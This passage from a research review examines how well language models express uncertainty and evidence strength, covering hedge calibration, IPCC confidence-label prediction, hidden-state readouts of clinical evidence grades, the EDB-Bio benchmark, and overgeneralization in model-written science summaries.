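Within each column the hedges fall in a sensible order, but their values differ greatly between columns. Qwen's confidence is higher when it writes "possibly" in a science answer than when it writes "probably" about a film. A hedge seems to mean something like "less sure than usual for this kind of question", and a student can't know what Qwen's usual confidence is.

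Across the 13 models, a phrase's average confidence predicted the model's confidence in new answers with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one. The phrases' averages were also close together, with a standard deviation of only 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model. At 8%, if the phrases averaged 0.80, a typical phrase would differ from that by about 0.06.

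Liu and Cohan conclude that models distinguish poorly between their own markers. They reject the explanation that the models were confident about everything, because confidence within each dataset generally ranged from 0 to 1. But a few very low values are enough to produce that range, so a mostly easy dataset could still raise every phrase's average. On HaluEval, Qwen's average confidence levels for "probably" and "possibly" are far apart.

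Their analysis of rankings is harder to explain away. Most models ranked the phrases in much the same order from one dataset to the next when "no hedge" counted as a phrase, but 11 of the 13 ranked them less consistently when it was left out. GPT-5's rank correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.33 (1 would be an identical order), and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 0.76 to 0.03, although Llama 3.3 70B's rose to 0.80. For most models, then, a reader can learn more from whether there is a hedge than from which hedge it is.

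*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested the reverse, whether hedges affect a model's confidence, by inserting "possibly" or "certainly" into factual statements and measuring how the model's probabilities changed. Smaller models were largely insensitive to expressions of doubt, while larger ones began to adjust their confidence to the wording. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters.

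### Telling a model to hedge

Most models hedge poorly unless asked to. Tao and colleagues put factual questions to a range of models, first with no mention of uncertainty and then with an instruction to hedge precisely when unsure. They rated the answers with their trained scorer and compared the scores with whether the answers were right. The table shows results on SimpleQA, with the models' stated percentages for comparison. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better.

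| Model | ECE: no instruction | ECE: told to hedge | ECE: stated number | AUROC: no instruction | AUROC: told to hedge | AUROC: stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.542 | 0.196 | 0.495 | 0.616 | 0.818 | 0.492 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.484 | 0.342 | 0.289 | 0.759 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.578 | 0.431 | 0.680 | 0.497 | 0.573 | 0.560 |
| GPT-5 | 0.471 | 0.467 | 0.431 | 0.504 | 0.528 | 0.723 |

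Adding one sentence to the prompt turned Claude Sonnet 4's hedges from a weak signal into a good one, much better than the confidence it stated in numbers. The same sentence barely improved GPT-5's hedges in this test, where the model ran with minimal reasoning. GPT-5's hedges became more reliable when it could reason more before answering.

Tao and colleagues trained the scorer behind these results on filtered human ratings. Four models wrote 40,000 sentences at five levels of confidence, and online workers rated 10,000 of them from 0 to 100, with five ratings each. The team then dropped ratings too far from the average among workers who had reliably followed the instructions. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings survived, and the final test set has 1,622 sentences, of which 64 express high confidence. On these sentences, the scorer's typical error is about 7 points, against about 14 for GPT-5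 with a simple prompt. But the filter probably removed real disagreement along with careless ratings. The team acknowledge that one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" as 30% and another as 70%.

Tao and colleagues are optimistic about hedges, while Liu and Cohan conclude that models can't keep to even their own scale. Their results conflict less than these conclusions suggest. When calculating AUROC, Tao and colleagues count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so a model can score well by separating plain answers from hedged answers and refusals. Liu and Cohan also found a signal in whether a model hedges, but the finer differences between hedges were unstable. The studies also use different measures, since Tao and colleagues compare wording with correctness and Liu and Cohan compare it with the model's agreement with itself.

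### Hedges in other languages

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected ratings of 560 hedged answers in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. Each rater gave a lower and an upper bound for how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was correct. These ranges were 22 to 29 points wide on average, so even a single reader doesn't take a hedge as a precise probability.

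Readings differed by language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least certain sentences, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most certain ones. The average range was 47–69% in Italian and 34–60% in Japanese. Some of that gap may come from the sentences themselves, which GPT-5 mini wrote and which weren't word-for-word translations of each other. Each language also had only seven to ten usable raters. These results suggest that a phrase table built from English surveys shouldn't be applied to Japanese answers without checking.

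Terranova and colleagues also tested 23 open model variants, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, hedges, and stated percentages. Some hedges implied less than 25% confidence in an answer chosen from four options, which is below chance. Calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French, and it still differed by language after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy.

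The ranking changed when models had to write an answer without seeing any options, which is closer to what a chatbot does for a student. In a smaller check with mid-sized models, hedges had an ECE of 0.490, better than the 0.537 for token probabilities. When a model writes freely, its token probabilities partly reflect how fluent the text is. Even so, the hedges were very poorly calibrated, with an average gap of 49 points between expressed confidence and accuracy.

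### People hedge for social reasons too

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, argue that this research treats hedging too narrowly. People hedge because they are unsure, but also to be polite, to avoid blame or to show respect to someone senior. A teacher who has no doubt that a student is wrong can still say, "You might have misunderstood this paragraph." Listeners take "possible" to mean a higher probability when a doctor is talking about deafness than about insomnia, apparently because they expect people to put bad news tactfully. Across studies, people have used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

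Models pick up the phrases from text written by people with all these motives, without a stable sense of when each applies. To test this, Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in different role-plays. In one the model was an employee trying to impress a boss, and in another it was a suspect under interrogation. They measured the use of markers with Yule's Y:

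$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{ad} - \sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad} + \sqrt{bc}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers with a strengthener, and $c$ and $d$ are the same numbers for answers with a hedge. If a model strengthens 36 right and 4 wrong answers, and hedges 16 right and 9 wrong ones, $Y$ is (18 − 8)/(18 + 8), or about 0.38. A value of 1 means that strengtheners appear only on right answers and hedges only on wrong ones, and −1 means the reverse.

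The models' scores ranged from perfect to reversed use of hedges, and the same model's score could change drastically between role-plays on identical questions. Stated percentages were also unstable, with calibration errors of up to 44 points. A chatbot told to act as a friendly tutor is also playing a role, so a developer can't assume that hedges tested under a neutral prompt will work the same way in the finished product.

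Ulmer and colleagues want models to imitate human uncertainty communication more closely, including its consistency and its adjustment to the listener. I think science students would benefit from consistent wording, but not from a tutor that softens a correction out of tact, because the softened sentence looks like scientific doubt. The IPCC instead gave its uncertainty terms fixed definitions so that authors' politeness would affect their meaning less.

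### Hedges that give a reason

An AI could answer a question about saffron tea with "It may help, but only two small trials have tested it" or with "It may help, but more research is needed." The first answer includes the reason for its hedge, so a student can check that reason and see what would change the answer. The second uses a stock disclaimer that would fit almost any treatment.

A phrase table gives these two answers the same score because both contain "may", which has a human rating of 0.495. Methods based on the model's record don't separate them either, since they group all sentences with "may" together. A trained scorer uses the whole sentence and might give the two answers different scores, but the difference would reflect tone. Tao and colleagues told their raters to ignore factual correctness, so a made-up trial would count as much as a real one. Their raters gave "The general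 consensus is that Cómbita's founding year is 1586" an average of 70, while a plain statement about where two people first met averaged 78. In science, a statement that experts agree should count for more than a bare assertion, but a scorer trained on tone may score it as a hedge.

If a model invents the two trials, repeated sampling may produce other answers that mention five trials or none, and these contradictions would lower the model's measured confidence in the sentence. This could expose an unstable reason, but not an error that the model repeats every time. The test prompts also leave little room for reasons, because they ask for about one sentence.

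A faithfulness score can penalise a good hedge. Suppose a model writes "Saffron may relieve depression" and all 20 further answers agree with it. The model's confidence is 1.00, but "may" counts as a confidence of roughly 0.5, so the answer scores about 0.5, the same as wording that carries no information. The hedge is correct because it describes the strength of the evidence, but the score is calculated as if every hedge described the model's confidence.

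*Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) comes closer to testing this second kind of hedge. It used controlled stories to test whether models can match expressions of certainty to situations, and found the models' performance limited and easily disrupted. Ulmer and colleagues call for models that explain why they are uncertain, but their experiments don't score such explanations.

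A teacher could catch some stock disclaimers by asking the same chatbot about saffron tea and about why carbon dioxide traps heat. If both answers end with "more research is needed", readers can't use the phrase to judge how settled either subject is. A specific reason for uncertainty, such as a lack of trials, takes more work to check because someone has to find out how many trials there are.

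## Comparison with graded evidence: can models say how strong the support is?

For some scientific claims, experts have already gathered the studies and graded the strength of the evidence. Researchers can ask a model how strong the evidence for one of these claims is and compare its answer with the experts' grade. Unlike a calibration test, this method gives a model credit for rating weak evidence as weak, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

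### Guessing the IPCC's confidence labels

IPCC reports give a confidence level in brackets after many of their statements. Lacombe and colleagues extracted such statements and separated each from its label to build their 2023 dataset, ClimateX. In June 2023 they gave 300 of the statements, without labels, to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Cohere's Command-XL. They told the models that each statement came from an IPCC report and asked for its confidence level ("low", "medium", "high" or "very high"). The models could also reply "I don't know", but did so at most 4% of the time.

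GPT-4 did best, matching 44.3% of the labels, or 47.0% when the prompt included four labelled examples. Picking at random would match 25%, and answering "medium" every time would match 33%. Three college-educated volunteers without scientific training matched 36.2%.

The team scored the labels from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high" and averaged the answers to see whether the errors tended to be too high or too low.

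| IPCC label | Correct score | GPT-4's average (with examples) | Volunteers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| High | 2 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| Very high | 3 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that all three models are overconfident about low- and medium-confidence statements. The averages do show this, but partly because of the scale. Nobody can rate a "low" statement below "low", so every mistake on one is an overstatement. A model that picked labels at random would average 1.5 in every row, so it would also look overconfident about low- and medium-confidence statements. Command-XL was clearly overconfident, since its ratings were about 0.7 of a level too high overall, while GPT-4's were only about 0.1 too high.

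GPT-4's main fault was avoiding both ends of the scale. It correctly labelled only 5 of the 50 low-confidence statements and 9 of the 50 very-high-confidence ones. This is serious for students, because these are the claims for which they most need a warning or a plain "yes".

Some of the right answers may have come from memory. The models were much better at telling the levels apart in the IPCC's 2021 report on physical science, which came out before GPT-3.5's training data ended, than in the two later reports. When GPT-3.5 was given examples, its average score rose by 0.44 for each step up the IPCC's scale on the earlier report and by 0.19 on the later ones (a perfect rater's would rise by 1). But the later reports cover different subjects (the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it), which could also explain the gap.

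### Longer reasoning and web search

Newer models reason at length before they answer, which has helped them a great deal in mathematics and coding. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested whether such reasoning also helps with the ClimateX labels.

| System | Labels matched | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% | +0.03 |
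| RoBERTa-Large, trained on ClimateX | 53.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | +0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, at its best reasoning length | 45.0% | +0.27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (no long reasoning) | 45.0% | +0.23 |
| GPT-4o (no long reasoning) | 44.0% | +0.28 |

When the team let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, its accuracy improved little at first and then fell, and it became more overconfident. The team suggests that the model is limited by access to information, not depth of reasoning. This seems plausible, because a model that lacks information about how many studies support a statement can still generate reasons why it might be true, and the longer it does this, the more convincing the statement may look.

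The results give little sign of progress in two years, at least for models working from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.7%, but GPT-4 had already reached 47.0% in the first study, with examples in the prompt. That difference is smaller than the margin of error, which is nearly 6 percentage points on 300 statements. Lacombe and colleagues write that the best models have improved markedly since early 2023, but they compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-3.5, which scored 39.7%.

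The jump to 89% with search is hard to interpret because the statements are online, in IPCC reports that print the label in brackets at the end of the sentence. A model that finds the sentence only has to copy the label. That would be good behaviour in a teaching tool, and better than guessing, but it doesn't show that the model can find a dozen ungraded studies and judge how strong their combined support is. It would need to do this for most questions students ask, because they have no IPCC label.

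RoBERTa-Large is a small language model from 2019, about a five-hundredth the size of GPT-3. After training on the other 7,794 ClimateX statements, it outperformed every large model without access to search. Its input contained only the statements, not the evidence behind them, so the wording or subject of an IPCC statement must carry some information about its label.

### Reading a grade from inside the model

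Tayebi Arasteh asked whether models register the strength of clinical evidence internally even if they don't report it. The study used 20,611 medical claims, each graded high, moderate, low or very low, and 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. These included general models, models with extra medical training, and models trained to reason at length.

As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. For each model, Tayebi Arasteh took these steps:

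1. Give the model a claim and record the hidden states at its last token.
2. Train a simple linear classifier on 14,425 claims to predict the grade from those numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results for each grade, and picks the grade with the highest total. The language model itself doesn't change.
3. Choose the layer that works best on 3,093 further claims, and test the classifier on another 3,093.
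4. Separately, ask the model to rate the evidence for the same test claims as high, moderate, low or very low.

The classifier, or "readout", did much better than the models' own statements. The table gives medians across the models that gave usable ratings. When given no examples, six of the 22 models failed to give usable ratings because they gave nearly every claim the same grade or ignored the answer format.

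| | Readout | Stated grade | Stated grade, after eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.1% | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Rank correlation with the true grade | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

The readout's 47% accuracy isn't impressive on this test. Picking one of the four grades at random would score 25%, but answering "low" every time would score 48.5%, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims are "low". The readout does contain information, since its AUROC was 0.718 (as a median over all 22 models, averaged over the four grades).

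The stated grades' 22% is also less bad than it sounds, since a model that always answered "moderate" would score only 24.6%. The errors suggest that many models leaned towards "moderate" when given no examples and towards "high" when given some, so they mostly overstated the evidence. The near-zero correlations are more worrying, because a claim the models rated "high" was hardly more likely to have good evidence than one they rated "low".

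### What the readout had learned

Tayebi Arasteh ran several controls that count against the idea that the models have information about how strong the evidence is but leave it out of their answers.

The first control was a classifier that used no language model, only counts of words and short strings of letters in the text. It reached an AUROC of 0.789, higher than the readout from any model's hidden states, and combining the hidden states with the word counts did worse than the word counts alone. The readout did outperform a classifier based on the claim's length, its number of hedges and how common its words were, so it wasn't merely counting "may" and "might". But once Tayebi Arasteh controlled for what the word counts could predict, almost none of the readout's signal remained.

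Another control trained the readout on claims from two grading systems and tested it on claims from a third. The three systems were the US Preventive Services Task Force's grades for services such as screening tests, the Community Preventive Services Task Force's grades for public health programmes, and a set of bands for the rigour of individual trials. The readout scored an AUROC of 0.520 on the system left out of training, which is about chance. When it was tested on a new medical topic instead, scores ranged from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use to a perfect 1.0 for cardiovascular disease. The very high scores occurred where a topic's claims came from a single source, so recognising the source was enough to get the grade.

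The grades themselves may explain part of this failure, since even a model that understood evidence perfectly would have lost marks on some of them. To combine the grading systems, Tayebi Arasteh had to map them onto one scale. A finding of insufficient evidence became "very low" if it came from the first task force and "low" if it came from the second. The first task force's D grade also became "very low", although a D is a recommendation against a service and can rest on good evidence.

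Most of the grades also come from software rather than expert judgement. About 96% of the graded claims are from Trialstreamer, a database in which software reads reports of randomised trials and estimates the probability that each trial has a low risk of bias. The top quarter of trials by this estimate became "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". Each of these claims is a sentence or so about one trial's findings. A reader told that vitamin A raised serum iron compared with placebo can't tell how well the researchers ran the trial, so even an expert in GRADE might do poorly on this test.

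The comparison between the readout and the stated grade was uneven because the readout learned what "moderate" meant in this collection from 14,425 examples, while the models had eight at most. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that better prompts or light training might narrow the gap.

In a set of claims arranged so that evidence grade and truth were unrelated, the direction in the hidden states that tracked grade predicted truth at chance (50.4%). This suggests that the direction does not simply track truth. The support is weak because most grades in that set came from a rule of thumb, and only the low and high grades had enough claims to use.

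Tayebi Arasteh proposes using the readout to flag weakly supported claims for a clinician to check. The readout's median AUROC on this task was 0.692, and its accuracy was 70.6%. About 73% of the test claims were weakly supported, so flagging every claim would have been slightly more accurate. The readout is more useful for deciding which claims to check first, and a plain text classifier does that about as well.

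The study gives good reason to distrust an evidence grade from a small open model, but it doesn't show how well the models behind today's leading chatbots would do. It tested no frontier model, partly because companies don't release the hidden states of their best ones. Extrapolating from its results would also be risky, because the readout, strangely, worked best on the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and worst on the reasoning models.

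### Revealing the evidence one experiment at a time

A fairer test would show the model the evidence. Igoe, Grand and colleagues, most of them at the company Edison Scientific, did this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) with a benchmark called EDB-Bio. It contains about 96,000 biological hypotheses. For each one, the model sees up to 16 related experimental results and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from a real experiment that the model doesn't see.

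Some of the hypotheses are about whether a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a particular line of cancer cells. Others are about whether a type of cancer cell needs a certain gene to grow, which researchers test by disabling the gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The rest are about whether a genetic variant is linked to a human trait.

In one case, the hypothesis was that belumosudil, a drug for a complication of transplants, lowers the activity of a gene called SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. A model trained on the benchmark was given seven results. In two, belumosudil had raised the gene's activity in other cell lines. The other five, with different drugs, showed no clear effect. The model's reasoning was that belumosudil probably raises the gene's activity in bowel cancer cells too, and it gave the hypothesis a 20% chance. The drug did raise it in the hidden experiment,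 so the hypothesis was wrong.

By asking for a probability after each result, Igoe and colleagues can measure how much that result persuaded the model. They use the weight of evidence, which is the change in the log-odds of the hypothesis. If a result moves the model's probability from $p_{k-1}$ to $p_k$, its weight is

$$w_k = 10\log_{10}\frac{p_k/(1-p_k)}{p_{k-1}/(1-p_{k-1})}$$

The unit of weight is the deciban. Suppose a model gives a hypothesis a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a new result raises it to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The odds have gone up by a factor of 4, so the result's weight is $10\log_{10}4$, or about 6 decibans. For a consistent reasoner, this means the result was four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A result that moved the model from 50% back to 20% would weigh about −6 decibans.

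Log-odds separate the strength of evidence from the probability the model assigned beforehand. For example, 6 decibans of evidence multiply the odds by about 4, which takes a model from 50% to about 80%, but from 90% to only about 97%. In percentage points, the second change is less than a quarter of the first, although the evidence is equally strong.

Weights can also show whether a final answer of 50% reflects no evidence or strong evidence on both sides, which a student would need to know. If one result weighs +6 and the next −6, the model's final probability is the same as if it had seen neither. Igoe and colleagues used pairs of equal and opposite findings to test whether models add up opposing results consistently. GPT-5.6 Sol's response to a pair differed from the sum of its responses to the two findings by only 0.26 decibans, and Claude Opus 5's by 0.55. For Qwen3, the open-weight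 model that the team later trained, the difference was 7.54 when it answered without reasoning.

### Good rankings, poor probabilities

On the main test of 6,000 hypotheses, half of them true, the frontier models ranked the hypotheses fairly well but estimated their probabilities poorly. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed measure related to expected calibration error (ECE). The three Ibis0 models are versions of Qwen3 trained on the benchmark.

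| Model | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.704 | 0.270 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.260 | 0.288 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.239 | 0.277 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.733 | 0.033 | 0.207 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.773 | 0.032 | 0.193 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.820 | 0.066 | 0.177 |

The frontier models' Brier scores were worse than that of a constant 50% prediction by more than the margin of error, though Igoe and colleagues describe them only as no better. The models were underconfident, meaning that the hypotheses came true more often than the models predicted.

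The models scored poorly mostly because their probabilities were badly scaled. When the team rescaled each model's figures to fit known outcomes, Claude Opus 5's Brier score improved from 0.277 to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.288 to 0.206, while the AUROCs hardly changed. A developer could make this correction only with a set of past questions whose answers are known.

The frontier models' rankings may also owe a good deal to what they already knew. Sixteen results moved Claude Opus 5 towards the truth by an average of only 1.4 decibans, about enough to go from 50% to 58%. On the CRISPR questions, neither frontier model clearly gained from seeing the evidence. Claude also gave broad summaries of a drug's effects more weight than experiments closer to the hypothesis, the reverse of the order that expert biologists had set. (The team allow that the experts' order could be wrong in places.)

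### Training on a proper scoring rule

To see whether training could fix this, the team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 32,000 hypotheses from each field. Two versions of the resulting model, Ibis0, stated a probability $p$ and received a reward based on the Brier score, $1-(p-\theta)^2$, where $\theta$ is 1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 if it wasn't. The third version, the classifier, outputs a number directly instead of writing one, and was trained with a different strictly proper score.

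The training removed most of the calibration error and improved discrimination. Qwen3 had started out behind both frontier models, but after training, two of the three versions ranked the hypotheses better than either of them. The version that reasoned before answering did slightly worse than the one that didn't, so this is another case in which reasoning did not help a model judge evidence.

The benchmark had a flaw. For 53% of the test hypotheses about genetic variants, the hidden result had appeared as evidence in a training question. Removing the affected questions barely changed the average scores, so memorised answers don't seem to explain the improvement.

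The transfer experiment is the most relevant because an educational system would have to handle subjects outside its training. The team trained the classifier on two fields, tested it on the third, and calculated how much of the full training's improvement over the original Qwen3 it kept.

| Field left out of training | Brier score | Improvement kept: Brier score | Improvement kept: calibration part | Improvement kept: discrimination part |
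|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and gene activity | 0.254 | 70% | 86% | 10% |
| CRISPR screens | 0.234 | 46% | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants | 0.299 | 26% | 58% | −7% |

Much of the calibration transferred, but almost none of the improvement in discrimination did. The classifier did better than a constant prediction of 50% in only one of the three fields.

Even the transfer of calibration may be weaker than it seems. Half of the hypotheses in every field were true, so a model could become better calibrated in a new field just by learning to keep its answers near 50%. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may account for the result. A test with different proportions of true hypotheses would show whether the model had learned anything more general.

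### Why underconfident here and overconfident elsewhere?

Models sound too sure in most calibration tests and, to some extent, on ClimateX, but on EDB-Bio they give probabilities that are too low. These results are compatible for at least two reasons.

In a calibration test, a model estimates how likely its own answer is to be right, whereas in EDB-Bio it estimates how likely a given hypothesis is to be true. Suppose a model gives 10% to a group of hypotheses and 40% of them turn out to be true. By EDB-Bio's definition, the model is underconfident by 30 points. But it has in effect answered "false" with 90% confidence and been right only 60% of the time, so in a calibration test the same answers would count as overconfident by 30 points.

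The models' responses to individual results also look overconfident, because every model changed its probability by more than the outcomes justified. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the changes in log-odds were about eight times too large. The true figures are probably less extreme, because small random variation in a model's stated probabilities makes its changes look larger. Still, a model can give hypotheses probabilities that are too low in general and also raise or lower them too much after each new experiment.

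The other reason is that true hypotheses are much more common in the benchmark than in ordinary research. Only about 9% of the drug measurements in the original data show a significant effect, and about 10% of the CRISPR results show a gene that the cells need. Igoe and colleagues selected the hypotheses so that half were true, but didn't include this information in the standard prompt. If a model starts with a 10% probability that a claim is true, and the evidence favours the claim by 4 to 1, its answer should be 31%. If it starts with 50%, its answer should be 80%.

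This explanation is inferred from the numbers, but the frontier models' errors partly support it. The catalogue behind the genetic-variant questions consists mostly of positive findings, so a low starting estimate would make less sense there. Claude Opus 5's calibration error was 0.08 on those questions and more than 0.30 in each of the other two fields. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a smaller difference in the same direction, but Qwen3's error was about as large on the genetic questions as elsewhere. Telling the models to start from 50% also helped only modestly and made their rankings worse, so the low starting estimate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

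If it is a large part, the frontier models' low probabilities may be more sensible outside the benchmark than within it. Ibis0's would be less sensible outside it, because Ibis0 learned them from hypotheses half of which were true. If it gave 80% to a claim of a kind that is usually false, the right figure could be nearer 31%. A tutor that assesses claims about supplements would have the same difficulty, because its probabilities depend on how often such claims hold up, and a student's question about saffron tea doesn't come from a balanced list.

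## Comparison with source papers: what summaries leave out

Many people now paste a research paper into a chatbot and ask for a summary. Nobody has graded the evidence behind most new papers, but researchers can still check the summary against the paper to see whether it claims more than the study did. A conclusion broader than the study supports is an overgeneralization. The main study to make this comparison is Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*.

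### Three ways to widen a finding

Suppose a paper reports: "In this sample of 60 adults with mild depression, those who took saffron extract for six weeks had fewer symptoms than those who took a placebo." Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of change that a summary might make to a finding like this.

| Change | The finding rewritten |
|---|---|
| Dropping the population | People who take saffron extract have fewer symptoms of depression. |
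| Past to present tense | In adults with mild depression, six weeks of saffron extract reduces symptoms more than a placebo does. |
| Result to recommendation | Adults with mild depression should take saffron extract. |

The first rewrite is a generic, meaning a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantifier such as "most" or "60%". The second keeps the population but presents the result of one trial as generally true. The third gives advice, which also depends on side effects, cost and the alternatives. Researchers may deliberately leave advice out of a paper because their evidence doesn't support it.

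Peters and Chin-Yee called a text "generalized" if its conclusions contained at least one of these forms. They counted a summary as overgeneralized if it was generalized but its source was not. Two coders classified the texts, and a third, who didn't know which ones came from models, checked 100 of them. The coders' agreement was high (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

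The three changes overlap, because generics and recommendations are usually in the present tense too. For the four oldest models, the number of summaries that overgeneralized exactly equals the number that moved from past to present tense, under every prompt. The headline rates therefore seem to be rates of tense change. They also leave out some real losses. An abstract already in the present tense counted as generalized from the start, so a summary that dropped "most" from it added nothing to the total.

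### How the models differed

The study covered 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts, 88 already contained a generalized conclusion, so a summary had little room to overgeneralize. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained one. The table shows how many summaries of the medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion.

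| Source of text | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely in every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across models, it nearly doubled the odds (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation. The instruction was about inaccuracies, not scope, so a model could follow it and still generalize by writing in the present tense. That would explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it increased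 generalization.

The study also concludes that newer models tended to do worse. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 clearly did, but with a plain request, DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 did slightly better than the older GPT-4 Turbo. The good reputation Claude models gained from this study also calls for some caution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count was 40 and ChatGPT-4.5's was 41, both about double the count for the abstracts, yet only ChatGPT-4.5 differed significantly from the abstracts.

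### The comparison with human summaries

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also collected summaries that medical experts had written for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. These summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

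Five times the odds means fewer than five times as many summaries. If 25% of human summaries contained a generalized conclusion, the odds would be 1 to 3. Multiplying them by 4.85 gives about 1.6 to 1, or 62% of the models' summaries, which is two and a half times as many. The comparison also included no Claude model, and its human writers were specialists writing for experts. University press offices have more reason to exaggerate and might have done no better than the models. Still, the result shows that a short summary can keep to the scope of a study.

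### Tests on newer models

All ten models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of this coding on models from 2026. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) notes that overclaiming still has no dedicated metric. In a blog post, *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch describes trying the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The generalizations didn't reliably appear, but one paper isn't enough to show that the problem has gone.

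The closest large test measured certainty instead of scope. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings, either as a paraphrase or as news for *The New York Times*. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. The table gives results for the news task.

| Model | More certain than the source | Less certain | Changed in total |
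|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 69.5% |

According to the same judge, human-written news stories about the same findings changed the certainty only 23.9% of the time. Belem and colleagues report that most models exaggerate certainty more often than they reduce it, but on this task GPT-5.4 did the reverse. Some of the changes may be too slight for readers to notice. When 129 people compared pairs of texts, they agreed with each other only weakly, although the judge matched their average opinion better than a typical person did.

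Studies conflict on how prompts and temperature settings affect distortion. In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made summaries worse and that a temperature of 0, the least random setting, cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. In Belem and colleagues' tests, a temperature of 0 made distortion more common, while instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty reduced it from 64.3% to 41.9% of news rewrites. The studies used different models and measures, which could explain the conflicting results. A developer would have to test such settings on the actual product.

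Five smaller models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims when rewriting or summarizing whole abstracts. Increases in certainty outnumbered decreases by between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. This task is closer to what a student would ask for, but Belem and colleagues haven't checked the judge against human judgments on texts of this length.

Models kept to the scope of their sources much better in a test of clinical answers. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from medical guidelines and support each claim with a word-for-word quote. A model judge then classified how claims went beyond their quotes. For every model tested, it found that under 4% of the quoted claims covered a broader population than the quote did. Of Claude Opus 5's 645 quoted claims, 9 broadened the population, another 40 strengthened a recommendation,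 and 5 turned an association into a cause. A far more common fault, found in 347 claims, was including a detail that was missing from the quote but usually present in the text the model had read.

This is encouraging, but the task was easier than Peters and Chin-Yee's. Guidelines already make general recommendations in the present tense, which left little room for most of the changes they counted. The judge's instructions also classified any population absent from the quote as an added detail, so some broadened claims may have been missed.

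### How people and models read generics

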